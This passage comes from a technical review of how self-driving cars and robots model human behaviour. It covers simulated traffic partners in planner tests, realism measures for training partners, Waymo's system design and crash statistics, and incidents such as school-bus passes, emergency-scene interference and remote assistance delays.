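| IDM planner, rules | 62 | 55 | 63 | 53 |
| PlanTF, imitation | 59 | 58 | 74 | 42 |
| DTPP, imitation and rules | 47 | 47 | 73 | 24 |

In the hard scenes, the planners' ranking changed only slightly. CaRL, a policy trained by reinforcement learning among IDM vehicles, came first with both kinds of traffic. In the dense lane changes, PlanTF and DTPP did best with IDM traffic, but the IDM planner did best with SMART traffic. The IDM planner only follows the vehicle ahead, so it probably did well by not attempting the lane change. There were only ten of these scenes, but they suggest that the choice of simulated drivers affects results most when coordination is hardest.

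Several planners scored higher in lane changes and turns with SMART vehicles than with IDM vehicles. IDM vehicles react mainly to the vehicle ahead in their own lane, so they do not make room for a car moving over from the side. SMART vehicles do make room. A low score in IDM traffic may therefore reflect flaws in IDM rather than in the planner.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) uses a different learned traffic model and ranks two leading planners in the opposite order to Hagedorn and colleagues on the hard scenes. Diffusion Planner, which imitates people, scores 76 and PDM-Closed 67, whereas Hagedorn and colleagues gave them 63 and 74. The two studies agree to within about a point with IDM traffic, so the learned drivers probably caused the reversal. Both learned models are meant to be realistic, and a designer who used only one could choose the wrong planner. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports results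 with replayed, IDM and SMART traffic, so readers can at least see this kind of disagreement.

### Does realism make a good training partner?

Simulated people also stand in for real people in training. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the most realistic ones are the best choice, using motorway driving and handovers.

Eight models represented human drivers. Three followed rules fitted to recordings from German motorways, three were neural networks trained on the same recordings, and two accelerated and steered at random. Another six models represented a person holding out an object in a handover. Two followed simple geometric paths, and four were trained on recordings of people. Three of those four reacted to the receiver's hand.

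The researchers trained a separate robot policy with each model, repeating the training three times. They then tested every policy with all the models in its domain, using versions fitted to different recordings. A policy's overall result was its average reward across these models.

They also scored the models for realism with several common measures. The Fréchet distance compares the average and spread of real and simulated movements. For a single feature, such as speed, its square is

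(difference between the averages)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

Density measures how closely the simulated movements cluster around real ones. Another measure averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence over hand-picked features such as speed and acceleration. For each measure, the researchers took the model it rated most realistic and calculated

regret = (best policy's reward − reward of the policy trained with that model) / (best reward − worst reward)

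Regret is 0 if the measure picks the best training partner and 1 if it picks the worst. The ranges in the table come from different ways of summarising the movements as numbers.

| Realism measure | Regret, driving | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 in all 14 settings |
| Density | 0.01 to 0.85 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Average divergence over hand-picked features | 0.00 | 1.00 |

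No measure consistently picked the best partner. The widely used Fréchet distance picked the worst partner in every handover setting. Density worked well for handovers but was unreliable for driving. The average divergence worked perfectly in one task but did the opposite of what a designer would want in the other.

Training a policy with the same kind of driver as in the test did not guarantee the best result. When tested with Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) drivers, a policy trained with IDM drivers earned an average reward of 26.9, and policies trained with five of the other models all earned more.

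The likely reason is that policies learn more from training with difficult partners. The three neural-network drivers crashed in 45 to 63 per cent of runs, while the rule-based ones almost never did. Policies trained with the crash-prone drivers still did well among the rule-based ones, but policies trained with rule-based drivers often did badly among crash-prone ones. Difficulty alone was not enough, because the random drivers crashed even more and were poor training partners.

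The neural-network driver that crashed most, in 63 per cent of runs, also had the lowest average divergence from real driving, which is a reason to be wary of using such a measure to certify a model of people. None of the learned drivers drove convincingly like a person, so the experiment shows only a limited amount about realism. All the tests were simulated, and the average reward included results with the random drivers. The study shows that these measures are unreliable for choosing a training partner, but it doesn't show which partner would best prepare a robot for real people.

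#### Training partners in crowds

A robot's behavior around pedestrians also depends on which pedestrian model it trains with. *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2025) trained 27 policies, one for each combination of three learning methods, three pedestrian models and three sets of training scenes. One pedestrian model was ORCA, in which walkers share the work of avoiding each other. The other two were social force models, one of which also accounts for the direction a person is facing.

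For SARL, the most successful of the three learning methods, the pedestrian model used in training mattered more than the one used in testing. Robots trained with ORCA came closer to people and moved more jerkily, especially in dense crowds. Training with the basic social force model produced the smoothest movement and left people the most space, while adding pedestrians' facing direction to that model made the robot's journeys shorter and faster. Van Der Meer and colleagues suggest that ORCA's pedestrians cooperate too readily to prepare a robot for a real crowd.

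No run in the main comparison ended in a collision, and every failure was a timeout. But the simulated people could see and avoid the robot, and SARL had done worse in Trautman and Patel's recorded crowds, where people could not respond to the robot.

### Trials with live people

In live trials, researchers don't have to guess how people react, but the trials are expensive and usually small. If a robot has no collisions in 20 trials, as in the science museum, its true collision rate could be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a collision. Researchers also cannot ethically stage the most dangerous encounters, and a supervisor beside the robot or a volunteer's curiosity can change how people behave.

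The choice of measurements also matters, because participants' ratings of fluency often fail to match measured waiting times. In *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, Kabir and Mysorewala (2025) surveyed more than 100 studies of robots trained by reinforcement learning to move among people. They found that there were no standard social measures and that policies were still hard to move from simulation to real robots.

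Few studies compare results from simulated and live partners, and the two clearest recent ones used Overcooked. State blocking scored well with unfamiliar AI partners and also ranked first with people. For the policy tree, using predictions during play tended to lower scores with AI partners but raise them with people. Tests with simulated partners can therefore identify a strong method but mislead researchers about whether it needs a model of its partner. Neither study shows how well simulated traffic predicts a car's behaviour among human drivers.

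### What a test of coordination would need

A test of how well a machine models people should concentrate on encounters whose outcome depends on the other person's decision, such as a merge in which two drivers arrive side by side at the same speed. Average scores over ordinary traffic mostly measure lane keeping. The test should also include several kinds of people the machine did not train with, including those who refuse to yield, those who are distracted, and those who have learned from earlier encounters that the machine always stops.

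Researchers would need to test how simulated partners react as well as how they ordinarily move. They could have a car cut in early, hesitate or brake unexpectedly in front of volunteers in a driving simulator, then check whether the simulated drivers respond the same way. Cornelisse recommends treating collisions as a separate requirement and measuring how the policy yields, negotiates and chooses gaps. The test should also record the burden on other people, such as hard braking or a long wait. To learn whether a human model helps, researchers would have to run the same planner with and without it.

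Some of the same encounters should then be repeated with live people. Karwowski used this kind of design in a doctoral thesis on robot navigation, running matching scenarios in a real laboratory and a virtual copy of it. A live trial can check whether the simulator ranks planners correctly without being large enough to measure rare crashes. In Mustafa and colleagues' simulated merges, one planner succeeded 75 per cent of the time and another 37.5 per cent. If the difference were as large among real drivers, about 25 merges with each planner would be enough to detect it four times out of five.

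## How robotaxis and delivery robots behave around people in service

Robotaxis in daily service are the largest test so far of machines operating among people. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, reports in its summary *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that other operators do not publish how far their cars travel without a human driver. The record shows how often Waymo's cars crash, but it offers much less evidence on whether a better model of people would have prevented a particular crash or blockage. The answer depends on how the cars choose their movements.

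### What Waymo's cars predict

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network with three main parts. The first combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of objects and a more abstract summary of the scene. The second, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed the third, a "World Decoder", which forecasts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. A slide in *ML at Waymo* by Tsui (2026), Waymo's head of machine-learning platform, lists both "agent predictions" and driving actions as outputs of the network.

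Waymo's cars therefore have an explicit predictor of people's behavior. It is probably closer to a black-box human model than to a theory of mind, because the company prefers to learn what is relevant from data "rather than brittle human priors" (Waymo, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

Waymo trains this network end to end, adjusting every part of it, including the parts that process sensor data, to reduce errors in the final output. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Tesla does the same. A network trained this way can still forecast what people will do, as Waymo's does, so end-to-end training alone does not mean that Tesla's cars drive without a model of people.

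Waymo rejects what it calls pure end-to-end driving, in which a network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because engineers cannot easily see how such a network reaches a decision. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, also told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and that a car on the road cannot simply reload. Waymo's cars therefore have a separate validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This layer does the same job as the safety layers researchers have placed over learned policies.

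Waymo also trains its cars in simulation through reinforcement learning, giving them rewards and penalties as they drive among traffic that reacts to them. The company considers replayed recordings insufficient for this training. Its design therefore combines a learned predictor, reinforcement learning and explicit rules, which research papers often treat as competing approaches.

The 2025 post does not explain whether a car's forecast of what another driver will do changes when the car considers a different movement, so it is unclear whether the cars model how they influence other drivers.

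Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human driving, but now has far more miles driven by its own software. Data from these miles shows how people respond to a driverless car, but only to movements that the cars actually make. The same problem limited Swamy and colleagues' black-box model.

Waymo's engineers also compare the car's performance with that of a model of a human driver. Waymo (2026) introduced this model, called ReD (Reference Driver), which simulates how a careful, competent person would try to avoid a collision.

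### Injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and others

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of injury crashes on those miles with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The counts include crashes that were other people's fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
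|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |

Across all crash types, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and also found significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, which describes the study as peer-reviewed, gives the reductions as 92 per cent for pedestrians and 82 per cent for cyclists.

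The main independent check is an IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read every incident description and counted only those crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent below the human rate of 4.06.

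Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, and three involved cyclists. The rate of pedestrian crashes was 0.24 times that of human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 1.69), and the rate of cyclist crashes was 1.19 times that of human drivers (0.38 to 3.69). The study gives good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often overall, but it is too small to show whether they are safer for pedestrians or cyclists.

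#### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo's larger figures for pedestrians and cyclists depend on its estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had. It estimates 65 cyclist crashes, or 0.24 per million miles, while the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' study is 0.05. Waymo raises its benchmark to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from whole urban areas.

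At the human rates in the IIHS study, drivers covering 271.3 million miles would have had about 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 with cyclists. Waymo had seven and nine, which is 69 and 34 per cent fewer, though the difference for cyclists could be due to chance. The two sources count slightly different crashes, so this is only a rough check. Waymo's local weighting is probably fairer, since drivers in a busy centre meet more cyclists than drivers in a suburb. Even so, the choice of benchmark changes the cyclist result much more than the pedestrian one.

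The results also vary by city. Teoh and colleagues found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests the gap may come from inconsistent standards for what counts as a police-reportable crash.

Empty cars complicate comparisons of crash severity because they have no occupants to injure. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used federal reports from all operators of automated driving systems (ADS) and found an injury in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66 per cent of those with human drivers. The figure for occupied driverless cars was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the difference. Empty cars cannot explain a fall in injuries to pedestrians.

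#### The dispute over what "safer" means

Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, published in January 2026, answered that we don't know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's cars put people in harm's way roughly 80 to 90 per cent less often than human drivers do on a wide range of measures. It also quotes one of Bloomberg's experts, Henry Liu, who found the numbers promising but had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study in July partly addressed that objection, but it still relied on Waymo's own mileage and incident reports.

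Another dispute is about which human driver to compare autonomous vehicles with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman wants to compare them with a "careful and competent" driver who adjusts to the surroundings.

A Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. A comparison of reaction times measures how quickly the car responded once the child was in danger, while Koopman's standard concerns whether it was already driving cautiously enough for a chaotic school drop-off. A car could react faster than any person and still fail Koopman's standard if it did not allow for a child appearing.

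### What crash counts reveal about coordination

A low crash rate does not show that an autonomous car predicts people's behavior well, because the low rate could also come from the car never being drunk or drowsy. But some types of crash depend more than others on predicting what another person will do.

Jang compared the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving from 2021 to 2024, which does not require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The cars may be better than people at judging oncoming vehicles, which these turns require, or they may make fewer of these turns. Jang used a language model to sort the crash reports, and a check that did not rely on the model could not confirm the difference under every weighting of the human data.

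Driverless cars were often standing still when another vehicle hit them. In crashes between vehicles on crossing paths, the driverless car was stationary at impact in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the figures were 65 and 6 per cent. This fits a cautious style of driving, but the figures can't be used to tell whether the stops were necessary.

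Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 per cent less often per mile than human-driven cars, even though needless or abrupt stops should make such crashes more common. With 13 of these crashes, the margin of error just includes no difference. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often, a figure based on two crashes. Waymo's own table shows the same pattern, with the smallest reduction in rear-end crashes. A car has less control over the driver behind than over its own distance from the vehicle ahead.

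A driverless car can also contribute to a crash without touching another vehicle. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026), citing CBS News, reports that an empty Waymo car stopped suddenly in the middle of a Denver street in August 2026 and set off a chain-reaction crash among three human-driven vehicles. Police did not blame the Waymo car and cited one driver for following too closely. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police records also leave out vehicles that were not touched. The exclusion treats both sides alike, but it means the comparison misses crashes that a car helps cause without contact, which matters if driverless cars stop unexpectedly more often than people do.

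These rates describe one company's cars and can't be applied to delivery robots, which are slower and lighter but share narrow pavements with people. The closest evidence for delivery robots comes from the airport cleaning robots and the Munich campus trial, and it covers awkward halts and operator takeovers, not injury rates.

### People who test the car, and people who cannot read it

In September 2026 a video showed a man hiding behind a pole and jumping into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. According to Carscoops' *Don't Play Chicken With A Tesla Cybercab*, the car stopped. He ran alongside it, crossed back into the road and appeared to try twice more, and the car stopped each time. A Jeep stuck behind it changed lanes to get past.

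The game of chicken predicts this behaviour when one side always yields. One clip does not show how common it is, but the automated minibuses in La Rochelle and Trikala had the same problem years earlier. The Cybercab was right to stop, whatever it had inferred about the man's motives. A model that recognised a person testing the car might have helped it protect the traffic behind, for instance by pulling over, but could not have made it safe to drive on.

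A crowd that deliberately surrounds a car would be harder still to handle. Joint prediction relies on people making room, and people who want to stop the car won't, so the planner would have no safe path even with a correct forecast. A procedure for staying put, reassuring passengers and calling for help would then be more useful than a better forecast.

The opposite misunderstanding happened in San Francisco in late August, when Ben Fisher was crossing a street with his two-year-old daughter and she fell. Maxwell reports Fisher's account that a Waymo car waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. Fisher believed she could easily have been killed. Waymo replied that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had already stopped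 before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

The two accounts differ on when the car stopped, but neither suggests that it failed to detect the child. Fisher said the car displayed a signal that it was yielding, but he did not wait to see whether it would, and few parents would have. If Waymo's account is right, the car had the correct plan, but Fisher had no reliable way to know it, because a light is weak evidence when a child is on the ground. That would be a failure of legible movement rather than of prediction. Waymo said it was still working on how its cars communicate their movements to pedestrians.

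### School buses, closed roads and emergency scenes

Some of the most persistent problems arise when the correct behaviour hardly depends on predicting what people will do. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its stop lights flashing, whether or not a child is about to cross. Waymo's cars sometimes drove past such buses, and the company recalled more than 2,800 vehicles. It said that it had finished installing new software in November 2025. Hawkins (2026) reports in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, is reviewing whether the update worked, because most of the incidents appear to have happened after that date.

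A bystander cannot tell whether a car failed to detect the flashing lights or detected them and applied the wrong rule. In either case, predicting that children may run out would be a useful backup, but a car that detected the lights and obeyed the rule would be safe without that prediction.

Two other failures show why the distinction matters, though neither required the cars to misunderstand people. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks in spring 2026, and the company's recall filing listed a recognition failure as one possible cause. In April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded street. According to Waymo, the car had detected that the water might be too deep, but it slowed down and kept going. Better sensors might help in the construction zones, but the car in San Antonio already had the information and responded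 badly to it.

In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. It said cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes are not rare edge cases. The agency did not identify any company or incident (Carrier Management, 2026).

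The letter groups failures to recognise a scene with failures to respond to it, so readers can't tell from it how many came from perception and how many from planning. A car that recognises flares and stays out of the scene has little need to predict what firefighters will do, but a car already inside must work out where the crew and their vehicles are heading before it can get out of their way.

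Hand signals require the most understanding of people. An officer may wave a car through a red light, so the car has to recognise the gesture, determine whom it is meant for and treat it as overriding the light. It also has to distinguish an officer from a passer-by making the same movement. Waymo uses its vision-language model to interpret such gestures in context. The model is too slow to control the car and is poor at spatial reasoning, so it supplies hints to a faster driving system. The company describes this as a strength of the design but gives no figures for how often the cars interpret an officer's gestures correctly.

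Crash statistics don't capture most of these problems. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, argues that regulators should test for them separately by having manufacturers demonstrate what a car does when emergency directions conflict with ordinary rules and when its confidence falls.

### Remote helpers and many cars at once

A car that cannot resolve a situation can signal a person elsewhere for help. US senator Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate these remote assistance operations after finding that companies' policies, standards and qualifications for their helpers varied widely. Tsipursky wants each helper to have defined powers and every action they authorise to be recorded.

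When a car blocks a street, it may have misread the people around it, or it may have correctly recognised that it needed help and then waited too long for a remote assistant to answer. The federal crash data cannot separate these two causes well. According to Teoh and colleagues, the database does not distinguish a remote person who steers the car from one who only advises it.

Delays could become serious if many cars needed help at once. If 200 cars meet the same unfamiliar problem and each needs one minute from one of 20 helpers, the last car gets its answer after ten minutes and may be stopped in traffic until then. Cars that share one policy are likely to stop for the same reason at the same time, whereas human drivers would make different decisions, good and bad, and some would clear the road.

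Cars that run the same software can repeat the same driving mistake. Five of the construction-zone incidents that Hawkins describes happened on one day, 19 April. Waymo responded by limiting freeway driving while it worked on a fix. Unlike human drivers, a whole fleet can be corrected with one update, but until the update works, every car has the same flaw.
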